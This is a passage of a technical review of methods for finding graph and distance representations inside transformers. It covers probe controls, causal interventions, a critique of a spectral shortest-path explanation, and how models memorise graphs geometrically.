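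The choice of layer can also raise the score. Park and colleagues used the last layer for the grids but layer 10 for the ring, because the ring was visible there. Researchers could remove this advantage by choosing the layer on one set of texts and measuring the cosines on another.

### Why a perfect fit can prove nothing

Suppose a researcher averages Llama-3.1-8B's activations for each of the sixteen words in a four-by-four grid, then fits a structural probe to the sixteen averages. The probe would map them to a perfect grid even if the activations contained no information about the grid.

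Let H be the matrix whose sixteen rows are the vectors, each with 4,096 numbers, and let the rows of Y be any sixteen target points. If the vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, then HHᵀ has an inverse and the researcher can set

Bᵀ = Hᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹Y.

Then HBᵀ = HHᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹Y = Y, so the probe maps every node exactly to its target. This is true whether Y is the correct grid, the same grid with its words shuffled, or a ring. It is also true if H is random numbers, since sixteen random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are almost certain to be linearly independent. Restricting the probe to two output coordinates doesn't prevent the exact fit, because a flat grid needs only two.

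The same thing happens in regression. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave models long strings of letters from a random process with hidden states. They used regression to predict, from each activation, the probability of each hidden state given the letters so far. For each string, they fitted the regression on 1,000 tokens and tested it on the other 4,000. Activations in Qwen3.5-9B, one of the models, have 4,096 dimensions, so the regression can match almost any targets on its 1,000 training tokens. The evidence therefore comes from the test tokens, where R² was high for the real targets and very low for shuffled ones.

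What the researcher holds out matters too. Holding out some pairs of nodes isn't enough, because the remaining pairs can fix every node's position. Nor is it enough to hold out later occurrences of the same words. If "apple" is always in the top left corner, a probe can recognise the word and supply the position itself. There are better choices:

- **New nodes.** The probe has to place a node that played no part in the fitting.
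- **New word assignments.** "Apple" is in the corner of one grid and the middle of another, so recognising the word doesn't help. Matsutani and colleagues fit each probe on 500 walks and check it on separate ones, with different assignments of fruit to nodes.
- **New graphs.** A probe fitted only on four-by-four grids may work only for that shape. Testing it on other graphs shows whether it measures distance more generally.

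In tests with new words, distances are a better target for a probe than coordinates. A random walk doesn't reveal which side of a grid is the top, so a probe can't recover the experimenter's row numbers. Distances avoid this problem because they stay the same when the grid is rotated or reflected.

These tests can also fail to detect a layout that exists. A shared probe works only if the model uses roughly the same directions for every graph. If the directions changed between texts, the probe would fail, even though the raw correlation within each text could still be high. A low score may also mean that the probe had too little training data. In *Before the Choice* (2026), which used 5,376-dimensional activations, one control probe's score rose from 0.39 to 0.62 to 0.75 as the number of training problems increased from about 218 to 421 to 852.

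### Controls

Researchers shuffle the labels to measure how well a probe scores when the labels have no real relation to the activations. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographical knowledge, shuffles the labels ten times, refits the probe each time, and reports 1 minus the ratio of the real error to the average shuffled error. If the real error were three steps and the average shuffled error were five, the score would be 0.4.

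However, shuffling breaks every link between activations and labels, including uninteresting ones. In a maze, the number of steps left usually falls as the transcript grows, so a probe that uses only the position in the text will easily beat shuffled labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem by shuffling labels only among reasoning states at the same position. A probe that beats this control must use information besides position.

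*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks, which measure how much a probe can memorise. A control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can learn the labels only by recognising words. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In labelling parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely changed its accuracy on the real task. A similar control for a graph would shuffle the words' positions in the graph once, use the same shuffled graph for every text, and train the probe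 to reproduce it.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes what selectivity measures. Its probe scored 74% on a control task and so looked like the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. Activations encode the word's identity, so a high control score may reflect information in the activations as much as the probe's ability to memorise. Low selectivity therefore makes a result ambiguous but doesn't refute it.

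Researchers also probe untrained networks to see how much of a score comes from the network's training. Hewitt and Manning passed ELMo's context-free word vectors through a layer with random weights, and the structural probe still recovered 60% of the tree's edges. Linking each word to the next recovered 49%. BERT's 82.5% is impressive because it is well above both figures.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fed points from a square into untrained networks with random weights. A linear probe recovered the points almost perfectly once the networks had about 100 hidden units. The researchers suggest also predicting the activations from the coordinates. In larger networks, the coordinates explained about 20% of the variation in the activations of an untrained network and 99% in one trained with a penalty on large weights. For a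 graph, this reverse score would show whether the layout is a main feature of the activations or a small part that the probe has picked out. The score can also be low because the model stores the layout faithfully on a curved surface.

Researchers use text-only baselines to check whether distance can be predicted from the prompt's text alone. Zhong and colleagues fit the same probes to word counts, and to activations from a statement presented without the problem it belongs to. For a maze, the baseline could be a regression that predicts distance from only the prompt's length and the coordinates of the agent and the goal.

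Those coordinates give the Manhattan distance, which is a strong alternative to hop distance as an explanation of a probe's results. The two distances are identical on an open grid, so no probe can tell them apart there, but walls can make them differ. In a three-by-three room with the middle column blocked except at the top, the bottom corners have a Manhattan distance of two but a hop distance of six. Researchers can test a probe on pairs of tiles with equal Manhattan distances but different hop distances. A probe that ranks those pairs correctly by hop distance must be using information about the walls.

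### Testing whether the model uses the layout

Researchers change activations while the model is running to find out whether a layout affects the output. In ablation, they remove part of the activations and measure how much worse the model performs. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the output of every induction head with zeros, then repeats the experiment with an equal number of randomly chosen other heads to test whether induction heads matter more than heads in general.

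Matsutani and colleagues ablate a layout by replacing each node's activation h with h − Π(h − h̄), where h̄ is the average over all nodes and Π keeps only the part in the probe's directions. All the nodes then coincide in those directions. Because other directions may contain the same information, the researchers fit a new probe and repeat the removal, for 20 rounds in their main results. They also remove equally large random parts of the activations and report how much more damage removing the layout does.

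A model may use a layout even if ablating it does little. Other heads may do the same job, and *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) notes that earlier studies often found little effect from removing a single head. Later layers may also undo the ablation. When Balcells and colleagues edited early layers, later ones seemed to restore the original information. If ablation does hurt performance, the loss of the layout may not be the reason, because the removed directions may also contain something else the model needs, such as the identity of the word. Comparing against the removal of random directions doesn't control for that.

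Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. For example, a researcher can copy an activation from a prompt with a walk on a grid into a prompt with a walk on a ring, then measure how far the answer moves towards the grid's. Because the copied activation is a real one, patching is less likely than zeroing to push the model into an abnormal state. But a whole activation contains everything the model has computed for that token. When Kowalyshyn and colleagues patched late layers, the preference for one graph transferred almost completely, possibly because those layers already contain the chosen answer. Patching too little can instead hide a real effect. Changing GPT-OSS-20B's activations one layer at a time, for instance, never altered its move in the maze.

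Park and colleagues edit only the first two or three principal components of the current node's activation, changing them to match another node's average. When they edited two components on the ring, the model's top answer was a neighbour of the new node 61% of the time, compared with 17% for a random edit.

Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations. Balcells and colleagues fit a regression that predicts the activation from the target quantity. Their steering vector is the predicted activation for the desired value minus the predicted activation for the current value. As a control, they insert a random value, which should not move the output towards the desired one. As another control, Kowalyshyn and colleagues compute the steering vector after shuffling which walks came from which graph.

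Successful steering shows that the model responds to a direction, but it may respond for a reason other than distance. For example, the direction for "two steps from the goal" might overlap with the one for "turn left". Balcells and colleagues faced this problem because their target quantity also determined the next-letter probabilities, so they ran extra tests that changed the target while keeping those probabilities the same. Very large steering vectors can also produce activations that would never occur normally.

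Even a clean edit may show only that the model uses a node's identity. If moving an activation to another node's position makes the model name that node's neighbours, the model may have identified the node and looked up its neighbours without comparing distances. A stricter experiment would move a candidate next state closer to the goal in the layout, leave the rest of its activation unchanged, and check whether the model becomes more likely to choose it.

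## Transformers trained to find shortest paths

Cohen and colleagues trained small transformers to find shortest paths and concluded that the models work by comparing distances between vectors. On their account, the first layer places a graph's edges in a spectral embedding, and the second layer picks whichever edge at the current node is closest to the target. This is an unusually direct claim that a transformer uses distances to plan. The measurements fit this explanation but also fit simpler ones, and other researchers have found different mechanisms in transformers that solve similar problems.

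### The task and the models

The problems came from about 12 million simple connected graphs with three to ten nodes, no two of which are the same graph with different labels. Cohen and colleagues used 80% of the graphs for training and the rest for testing, so the test graphs had new structures as well as new labels. They drew about a million training problems and 500,000 test problems, balancing the path lengths as far as they could because long shortest paths are rare in such small graphs.

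Each prompt lists the edges, the nodes, the start and the target, in that order. The model then writes the path one node at a time. The researchers repeatedly relabelled the nodes and shuffled the edges, which prevented the model from relying on particular labels or positions. If a problem had several shortest paths, the training data contained only one of them.

The models had two layers, activations of 512 numbers, and one, two, four or eight attention heads. Accuracy on the test graphs reached 99.42%, while one-layer models failed to learn the task. Models with more heads did better, but even the one-head model usually gave more than 95% of its probability to correct paths at its hardest length, five edges. Most failures occurred when several other paths were only slightly longer than the shortest.

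The models first learned one-edge paths, which they can copy from the prompt. Accuracy on all longer paths then rose together, which suggests that the models learned a single method for all of them, rather than one that extended to longer paths as training continued.

To find the model's method, the researchers looked at where the second layer attends while the model writes paths of at least three edges. One head attends mainly to the tokens that mark the end of each edge at the current node (the last node written), and another to the same tokens for edges at the target. In the four-head model, the current-node head gave its markers an average normalised attention of 0.75, compared with 0.03 for other edges, and the target head gave 0.87 compared with 0.04. The contrast was much weaker in the two-head model, with 0.83 compared with 0.28 for the current-node head and 0.87 compared with 0.45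 for the target head. The current-node head also attended less to the edge that the path had just used, which may help the model avoid turning back.

### Edge activations and the line graph

Because the second layer reads edge markers, Cohen and colleagues compared the markers with the graph's line graph, which has one node for each edge of the original graph and joins two nodes if their edges share an endpoint. A path of four nodes has three edges in a row, so its line graph is a path of three nodes. The line graph of a six-node ring is another six-node ring. A complete graph of ten nodes has 45 edges, so its line graph has 45 nodes.

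A planner that knows exact distances in the line graph can use them to find shortest paths in G. Suppose the current node and the target are d edges apart. Among all pairs made of one edge at the current node and one edge at the target, the closest pairs are d − 1 hops apart in the line graph. In any such pair, the edge at the current node begins a shortest path, so the planner can move along that edge and repeat the process from the next node.

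The researchers compared the markers with the line graph's spectral embedding on 10,000 test graphs. For each graph, they:

1. relabelled and shuffled the graph 100 times, and recorded each edge marker's activation after the first layer
2. computed the principal components separately for each version, kept the first few, measured the distance between every two edges, and averaged these distances over the 100 versions
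3. took the eigenvectors of the line graph's normalised Laplacian with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues, and measured the distance between every two edges in those coordinates
4. rescaled both lists of distances to run from −1 to 1 and computed the cosine between them.

They tried up to 20 principal components and up to 20 eigenvectors. The models with one, two and four heads had best cosines of 0.928, 0.907 and 0.909, all using four components and four eigenvectors. The eight-head model's best was 0.826, using 20 components and seven eigenvectors. Accuracy tended to rise with the number of heads, so the model with the weakest match to the spectrum was among the most accurate.

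An edge marker can't reflect edges listed later in the prompt. Averaging over shuffled edge lists fills in the missing information, but the model has to solve each problem from a single prompt, without this averaging.

### Spectral Line Navigation

From these findings Cohen and colleagues derived an algorithm, Spectral Line Navigation, which runs without the neural network. It first computes the spectral embedding of the line graph using k eigenvectors. Then, starting at the source, it repeats these steps until it reaches the target:

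1. Collect the vectors of all edges at the current node and of all edges at the target.
2. Measure the straight-line distance from each edge in the first group to each edge in the second.
3. Find the smallest distance, and move along the current node's edge in that pair.

Take a ring of six nodes numbered 0 to 5, with 0 as the start and 2 as the target. Its line graph is also a six-node ring, so two eigenvectors place the six edges at the corners of a regular hexagon. With sides of length 1, the distances are:

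| Edge at node 0 | To edge 1–2 | To edge 2–3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 1 | √3 |
| 0–5 | √3 | 2 |

Edge 0–1 has the smallest distance, so the algorithm moves to node 1. Edge 1–2 now connects the current node to the target. Its distance to itself is 0, so the algorithm moves along it to node 2, the target.

With one eigenvector instead of two, the result depends on which of the ring's equally valid eigenvectors the software returns. Suppose the eigenvector gives the edges 0–1, 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5 and 5–0 the values 1, ½, −½, −1, −½ and ½. Edges 0–5 and 1–2 have the same value, so the distance between them is 0 and the algorithm steps to node 5, the wrong way round the ring. If the values are instead 0, 0.87, 0.87, 0, −0.87 and −0.87, the algorithm steps to node 1.

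Using more eigenvectors doesn't always help either. With all five non-constant eigenvectors of this ring, every pair of edges is √2 apart, so the distances give the algorithm no basis for choosing a direction. In general, when the eigenvectors have equal length, increasing k gradually removes the information about distance.

Cohen and colleagues report that the algorithm solved 99.32% of the test problems, almost the same share as the transformer. But they seem to have chosen k, the number of eigenvectors, separately for each graph by checking which value gave the right path. They write that one eigenvector was enough for roughly 80% of graphs and that they "needed to increase" k for others, and they plot how often the algorithm needed each k to succeed. A planner can't choose k this way because it doesn't know the right path in advance. If k had to be the same for every graph, the best value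 would solve at least about 80% of the problems, since k = 1 does, and at most 99.32%.

Even a fair score of 99% would be weak evidence about how the transformer finds paths, because any two accurate methods get similar scores. Ordinary breadth-first search gets 100%. The paper doesn't check whether the algorithm and the model fail on the same problems, or whether they choose the same path when several are equally short. Either comparison would be more informative than the score.

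### Problems with the spectral explanation

A much simpler first layer would also match the line graph's spectrum. Suppose each node label has its own vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the others, and the first layer just adds the vectors of an edge's two endpoints at that edge's marker. The dot product of two markers' activations is then the number of endpoints the edges share, which is 2 for an edge with itself, 1 for two edges that touch, and 0 otherwise. As a matrix, these dot products are

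2I + A′,

where I is the identity matrix and A′ is the adjacency matrix of the line graph. The principal components of the activations are the leading eigenvectors of this matrix after centring. If every edge touches the same number of other edges, they are exactly the line graph's Laplacian eigenvectors, starting from the smallest non-zero eigenvalue.

On the six-node ring, for instance, the first two components of these sums put the edges at the corners of a regular hexagon, although each marker records only its two endpoints. The match is looser on less regular graphs. A high similarity between principal components and the line graph's spectrum could therefore arise even if the model computes no distances.

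Endpoint sums would also explain how the match could appear after one layer. *Graph Transformers Dream of Electric Flow* (Cheng, Carin and Sra, 2024) showed that a simplified transformer can compute Laplacian eigenvectors, but its construction repeats an approximation step over many layers and receives the whole graph at once. This doesn't prove that a single layer can't compute them, but a single layer in which each marker has access only to the earlier edges is unlikely to.

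However, endpoint sums can't account for the models' accuracy. If the second layer read only the edges at the current node and the target, and each marker held only its endpoints, the model could find paths of one or two edges. On a path of three edges it would have to guess, because it would have no information about which neighbours of the current node connect to which neighbours of the target. The models must also use information about other edges, but the correlations don't show where they get it.

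A useful test would measure distances between the full activations, rather than their projections onto principal components, for pairs of edges that share no endpoint. These distances would all be equal if the model represented each edge as the sum of its endpoints, but would rise with the number of hops if it had laid out the line graph.

Cohen and colleagues argue that a model's width, the number of coordinates in each activation, must exceed the number of edges, because the line graph's Laplacian has a row and a column for every edge. With graphs of up to 45 edges, models of width 64 or more learned the task, but a model of width 32 did not. Width 32 was enough when they capped the graphs at 15 or 25 edges, but not at 35.

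These results fit the prediction, but the prediction doesn't follow from Spectral Line Navigation, which needs only k numbers for each edge. In three of the four models, the best match used k = 4. Storing a whole row of the Laplacian at a marker would take one number per edge, but a model that did this would be storing the graph's connections rather than a spectral embedding. The failures may also have a more ordinary cause, since wider models learned faster at every size and capping the number of edges makes the task easier by removing the densest graphs.

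### Other ways of finding a path

Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*, describe the mechanism closest to Spectral Line Navigation, although this mechanism compares nodes instead of edges. Their model learned to find paths in a single directed acyclic graph of 200 nodes, in which edges are one-way and no route returns to its starting point. Because the graph never changed, the prompt gave only the goal and the start, and the model had to store the edges in its weights.

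The researchers reduced the model to one attention layer and found that it attends mainly to the goal and the current node. They then wrote out a simplified version of its computation, which scores each possible next node w as

u(w) · (v(current) + v(goal)),

where u and v are vectors taken from the trained model. The part that involves the current node has to favour nodes with an edge from it. The part that involves the goal falls as the average path from w to the goal gets longer. The node with the highest score comes next.

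This formula found valid paths for 99.8% of 500 new pairs of nodes, compared with 99.6% for the model, and more than three quarters of its paths were identical to the model's. The comparison is more convincing than the one for Spectral Line Navigation because it uses the model's own vectors and checks which paths the model takes. The formula also explains why the model preferred short paths although its training paths were chosen at random. A width of about 20 was enough for this graph with roughly 1,000 edges, so distance-based navigation doesn't always need more coordinates than edges, at least when the graph is in the weights.

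Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, found a search procedure that doesn't use distances. Their model receives the shuffled edges of a binary tree, a root and a leaf, and writes the path from the root to the leaf. It solved 99.7% of unseen trees. The first layer copies each edge's upper node onto the token for its lower node. Later layers then move up from the leaf one edge at a time. For the path 7, 3, 9, 5, the second layer finds that 9 is above 5, and the third finds that 3 is above 9. Node 3 is directly below the root, 7, so it is the correct next step.

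The researchers tested this by replacing the output of each layer's attention head with its output from a different tree that had the same node at the height where that layer should be working. If the head passes on only the identity of that node, the swap should make no difference. For paths of up to five edges, the most that the model's six layers can climb, the swap made almost no difference.

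For longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes in parallel. It stores these partial paths at tokens that have no other use, such as commas, and joins them to the main path. Replacing the activations at those tokens barely affected the model's predictions for paths of up to five edges but clearly worsened them for longer paths. As a fallback, the model favours children of the current node that have children of their own.

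*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) identified another procedure in a model that had to name the next node on any path through a directed acyclic graph. The model builds up a set of reachable nodes for every node at once. If node 1's set includes node 3, and node 3's set includes node 5, the next layer can add node 5 to node 1's set. Because each layer merges whole sets, the sets can in principle double in size at every layer.

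To show this, the researchers changed individual attention weights on 2,000 problems and recorded which ones affected the answer. They then altered node labels and positions to find what information each of those weights depended on. The merging procedure accounted for almost all the trained models' examples, but they didn't find it when they ran the same analysis on an untrained model. Fewer training runs succeeded as graphs grew, and making the models larger didn't help.

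### How task and depth could explain the differences

The four studies set their models different problems:

| Study | Layers | Graph | Required answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 2 | New undirected graph in each prompt, up to 10 nodes | A shortest path |
| Khona and colleagues | 1 in the analysed model | One directed acyclic graph of 200 nodes, memorised | Any path |
| Brinkmann and colleagues | 6 | New binary tree in each prompt, 16 nodes | The only path from root to leaf |
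| Saparov and colleagues | 6 | New directed acyclic graph in each prompt, up to 41 nodes | The next node on any path |

Climbing from the goal works well in a tree because each node has only one parent. In an undirected graph, a backward step can lead to several neighbours. A two-layer model that uses its first layer to assemble edges also has only one layer left for climbing.

Sets of reachable nodes are useful in a directed graph, where a wrong turn may make the goal unreachable. In a connected undirected graph, every node can reach every other, so these sets can't help a model choose its next step unless it also represents the number of steps to each node. Cohen and colleagues' task therefore requires some information about distance, unlike the tree and directed-graph tasks.

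Two layers can also obtain that information without a spectral embedding. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) study models that decide whether two nodes are connected. They prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can do this whenever the nodes of each connected component are at most 3ᴸ edges apart. An attention layer multiplies three copies of its input together, as queries, keys and values. If the input covers routes of up to r edges, the output can cover routes of up to 3r. Two layers can therefore cover routes of up to nine edges, the length of the longest possible shortest path in a ten-node graph.

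Ye and colleagues' models have an easier input than Cohen and colleagues' because they receive the full adjacency matrix and every node can attend to every other. But the proof shows that counting routes could cover all the ten-node problems in two layers. Counting routes could also produce a spectral pattern as a by-product, because multiplying repeatedly by the adjacency matrix amplifies its leading eigenvectors. When all nodes have the same degree, these are the Laplacian eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues.

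*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves results about depth for models that search by trial and error, writing down each node they visit and backtracking from dead ends. Two layers are enough, and in the paper's construction the first layer copies information from the preceding token, much as the tree model's first layer does. With only one layer, the product of the number of heads, width and numerical precision would have to grow with the square of the number of nodes. A model with k ≥ 3 layers can look 1 + 2^(k−3) edges ahead, or two edges with three layers and nine with six.

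Cohen and colleagues' models can't use this search to find shortest paths, because every node they write becomes part of the answer. They have to look ahead before each step, and they do this with two layers. This is consistent with Ma and Sojoudi's constructions, which give only a lower bound on what a given depth can achieve. On graphs of ten nodes, a model might also learn many special cases instead of a general search. Training models of two to six layers on the same graphs and applying the same tests would show how much of the difference between mechanisms comes from depth.

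### Later studies and causal tests

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the spectral result or an experiment that edits the models' edge activations. In the closest later study, *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*, Dai, Lo and colleagues (2025) gave five-layer models a list of edges and asked for a shortest path. They trained a simpler network to imitate the model's layers and traced which tokens contributed to each answer. In their example, the path from node 4 to node 7 goes through node 5, and the model combines the edges 4–5 and 5–7 to choose 5.

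Dai and colleagues call this token merging and don't mention spectra, but the example also fits Spectral Line Navigation, because the two edges share an endpoint and so are its natural choice too. Paths of three or more edges would be a better test. The result is also harder to interpret because the prompts show parts of a single larger graph, and the models partly memorised which nodes are neighbours in it. *GraphGhost* (2025) traces a five-layer path-finding model in a similar way and attributes its choices to associations between tokens rather than to an explicit logical structure.

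Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) provide causal evidence in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* that training on shortest paths doesn't necessarily produce a map. They trained 12-layer models on four-by-four grids whose nodes had arbitrary names. One model learned to continue random walks. Another learned to give the shortest path between two nodes after seeing a walk that visited every node once.

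The random-walk model's activations formed a recognisable grid in the middle layers, and a linear probe recovered the nodes' coordinates with an R² of about 0.93. The shortest-path model gave nearly the same activation to nodes that were mirror images of each other across the middle of the grid. It solved its own task perfectly but found only 3.6% of the straight paths from one edge of a five-by-five grid to the opposite edge.

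To test what the models relied on, the researchers set the activations of all past direction words, such as "north", to zero at a chosen layer. The random-walk model failed at closing loops of four or more steps when they did this in the early layers, but made no errors when they did it at layer 8 or later. By layer 8 it had evidently combined the directions into a record of its position. The shortest-path model's accuracy recovered only gradually as the chosen layer got later, which suggests that it kept working from the list of directions. The result shows that a model can produce correct shortest paths without an orderly layout of the nodes, but not that shortest-path training always prevents a map from forming, because the two models differ in both task and training text.

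In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied a 48-layer model trained on random walks through Manhattan, with the destination given at the start. Its activations contain what they call a goal compass, a circular pattern that represents the direction from the current intersection to the destination. When they set the compass to a chosen direction, the model followed it for the next 12 moves, with a median error of 18 degrees. When they removed the compass, the model still made legal moves but often failed to reach distant destinations.

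The compass represents a bearing, not the number of moves left, so it isn't evidence for a layout of graph distances. But the experiment separates choosing a legal move from choosing a useful one, which correlations can't do. A similar edit to Cohen and colleagues' models would pick an edge that leads away from the target and shift its marker towards the markers of the target's edges, within the four leading principal components. If the models choose the edge whose marker is nearest to those of the target's edges, they should take this wrong edge.

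## Models that memorise one graph in their weights

Cohen and colleagues' transformers were given a new graph in every prompt, whereas Khona and colleagues' model memorised a single graph during training. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can find paths through memorised graphs with tens of thousands of nodes. A similar model given the graph in the prompt fails when there are only two paths to choose from. The researchers attribute the difference to the vectors that the memorising model learns for the nodes. Even when the model trains only on single edges, these vectors come to reflect how close nodes are in the graph, including nodes several edges apart.

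### The path-star task

A path-star graph consists of separate paths of equal length that start at a shared root and each end in a leaf. The model receives a leaf and has to write the path from the root to it. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the task in 2024 to defeat models that learn by predicting the next token. Every node after the root has only one parent, so an easy solution is to trace the path back from the leaf and reverse it. The only real decision is which node to write first after the root.

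When the graph is in the prompt, the model learns a shortcut for the later nodes of a path and fails to learn the first. During training, it sees the correct path up to the node it has to predict, so it soon learns to look up the latest node in the edge list and copy its child. This rule gets every node right except the first. The later nodes then produce almost no error, so training on them doesn't help the model learn to work back from the leaf. It has to learn the first node from that node's error alone, which falls only if the model gets a whole chain of lookups right. In practice, it picks a path at random and follows it to the end. Noroozizadeh and colleagues reproduced this failure on graphs with 2, 10 and 20 paths.

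In their own version the graph never changes, and the prompt contains only the leaf. Some training examples give a node and one of its neighbours, and these cover every edge in both directions. Others give a leaf and its full path, but only for 75% of the leaves. For the remaining leaves, the model has seen the edges of the path only one at a time.

The three graphs had 5,000 paths of five nodes, 10,000 paths of six and 10,000 paths of ten. These lengths include the root, which all paths in a graph share, so the second graph has about 50,000 nodes. The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer and a similar-sized Mamba, which carries a running summary of the text instead of using attention. Accuracy on the unseen leaves was always far above chance, and both models reached 100% at best. A random guess at the first node would be right once in 5,000 or 10,000 attempts, depending on the graph.

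The models also succeeded when the researchers trained them on only the first node of each path, so the later nodes could not help. Earlier models that found paths in memorised graphs had an easier task. Khona and colleagues used a much smaller graph, and their test paths overlapped with the training paths. The training paths also varied in length, so short ones could prepare the model for long ones. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also tried trees that branch at every node. The transformer again beat chance, but did much worse when the test paths lay in branches that no training path had entered.

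### Two ways to store the edges

Let f(u)[v] be the score that a model gives node v as the next token after node u. In associative memory,

f(u)[v] = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v),

where Φ(u) is the vector for u and W is the sum of Φ(a)Φ(b)ᵀ over all edges (a, b). The vectors are random or perpendicular, so they carry no information about the graph. The matrix W works as a lookup table, giving a score of about 1 to each edge and about 0 to every other pair.

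In geometric memory, the simplest formula is

f(u)[v] = Φ(u) · Φ(v).

The vectors have to store the edges because there is no table, and their dot products also reflect how close two nodes are when they share no edge.

Take a root R with two paths, A1 to A4 and B1 to B4, and ask which of A1 and B1 leads to the leaf A4. A1 is three hops from A4, and B1 is five. For associative memory, give each node its own axis. For geometric memory, give R a vector of length 1, and give every other node half its parent's vector plus √3/2 along a new axis. All the vectors then have length 1, and two nodes d hops apart have a dot product of (½)ᵈ. The scores from A4 are:

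| Node | Hops from A4 | Associative score | Geometric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| A2 | 2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| A1 | 3 | 0 | 1/8 |
| B1 | 5 | 0 | 1/32 |

Both methods fit every edge, because each node's neighbours score higher than all other nodes. (For the geometric model, this excludes each node's score of 1 with itself.) But the lookup table gives A1 and B1 the same score, so it can't answer the question in one step. Multiplying by W three times would separate them, but a model would have to learn that procedure in training, whereas with the geometric vectors it only has to compare two dot products.

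The trained models' vectors fit the geometric account. A leaf's vector was more similar to the vector of the first node on its own path than to those of the first nodes on other paths. When the researchers froze the node vectors at their random starting values, the transformer hadn't learned the task after 50,000 passes through the training data.

The path-star results are weaker evidence about graph distance. A model could solve the task by giving all the nodes on a path nearly the same vector, which would identify the path but lose the distances along it. Better evidence comes from small graphs. On a 15-node ring, the similarity between a transformer's vectors for two nodes fell gradually as the nodes got farther apart around the ring, although the model had been trained only on edges.

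### Explanations that fall short

The pattern also appeared in large path-star graphs when the models trained only on edges, weakly in the transformer and strongly in Mamba. This suggests that a model can arrange its nodes this way without learning to find paths. With further training on paths, the edge-trained transformer briefly reached high accuracy on unseen leaves before its performance collapsed.

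The model also has enough room for a lookup table. Earlier theory suggests that a layer of width 400 can store roughly 400², or 160,000, associations, and the 50,000-node graph has about 100,000, counting each edge in both directions. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested this directly on the small graphs. They froze the node vectors and trained one layer between them, and the layer memorised every edge.

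The lookup table was also quicker to learn. In a wide network it took two training steps, whereas the geometry took 100 to 200. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two-step result used a learning rate of 0.1, at which the geometry didn't form properly. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that training produces a geometry because it can't produce the lookup table.

Saving space does not seem to explain why models learn a geometry for sparse graphs. A lookup table needs about |E| log₂|V| bits for |E| edges and |V| nodes, while a geometry needs a few coordinates for every node. For the 15-node ring, the paper's formulas give 59 bits for the table and 87 for a two-dimensional layout. Storing each edge in both directions doubles the table to 117 bits, which would make the layout smaller, but small graphs developed a geometry even when the training data contained each edge in only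 one direction. In a dense graph, edges far outnumber nodes, so a geometry could take much less space than a table.

These experiments rule out the simple versions of each explanation, but a geometry doesn't always form. On the ring, a network whose node vectors started small developed a geometry without any regularisation (training penalties that discourage complicated solutions). When the vectors started about 50 times larger and the learning rate was low, the same network stored the edges purely as a lookup table. Raising the learning rate, penalising large weights and randomly switching off units during training each made the result more geometric.

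### How training on edges can produce eigenvectors

To find the source of the geometry, the researchers studied a model with no room for an ordinary lookup table. It is a simple form of Node2Vec, a method for turning a graph's nodes into vectors. Each node i has one vector vᵢ, and the model predicts node j after node i with probability

p(i, j) = exp(vᵢ · vⱼ) / the sum of exp(vᵢ · vₖ) over all nodes k.

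Training on edges pulls each vector towards its neighbours' vectors and pushes it away from those the model already considers likely. If the rows of V are the node vectors and P holds the probabilities, each step changes V by ηCV, where η is the learning rate and

C = (D⁻¹A − P) + (D⁻¹A − P)ᵀ.

If the vectors start out long and nearly perpendicular, the model almost always predicts the same node it was given. P is then close to the identity matrix, and C is close to a negative graph Laplacian, which for the six-node ring is exactly −L. The eigenvalues of −L are 0, −1, −1, −3, −3 and −4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step multiplies the parts of V along the corresponding eigenvectors by 1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, so the parts that change fastest around the ring shrink most.

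As the vectors lose their initial independence, the model moves probability from each node to its neighbours, and C's eigenvalues rise towards zero. The slowest-shrinking parts therefore stop shrinking while they are still large. If C stayed the same, everything except the constant part would eventually vanish. On the six-node ring, the shrinking can stop when these parts form a regular hexagon with corners about 1.08 from its centre. There the model gives 39% probability to the node itself, 22% to each neighbour, 7% to each node two hops away and 4% to the opposite node. C multiplies both of the hexagon's coordinates by zero, so training stops changing them, but it still shrinks any pattern that varies faster around the ring.

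Noroozizadeh and colleagues observed the same behaviour in experiments. They gave each node 100 coordinates, far more than a small ring or grid needs, and the vectors still ended up in two dimensions, along the slowest-varying eigenvectors. They call this a spectral bias. Their explanation assumes that P and the vectors' dot products keep the same eigenvectors throughout training. Symmetry guarantees this on a ring, but on other graphs it has been observed, not proved. Very long training may make all the nodes' vectors coincide on some graphs, so the result can depend on when training stops.

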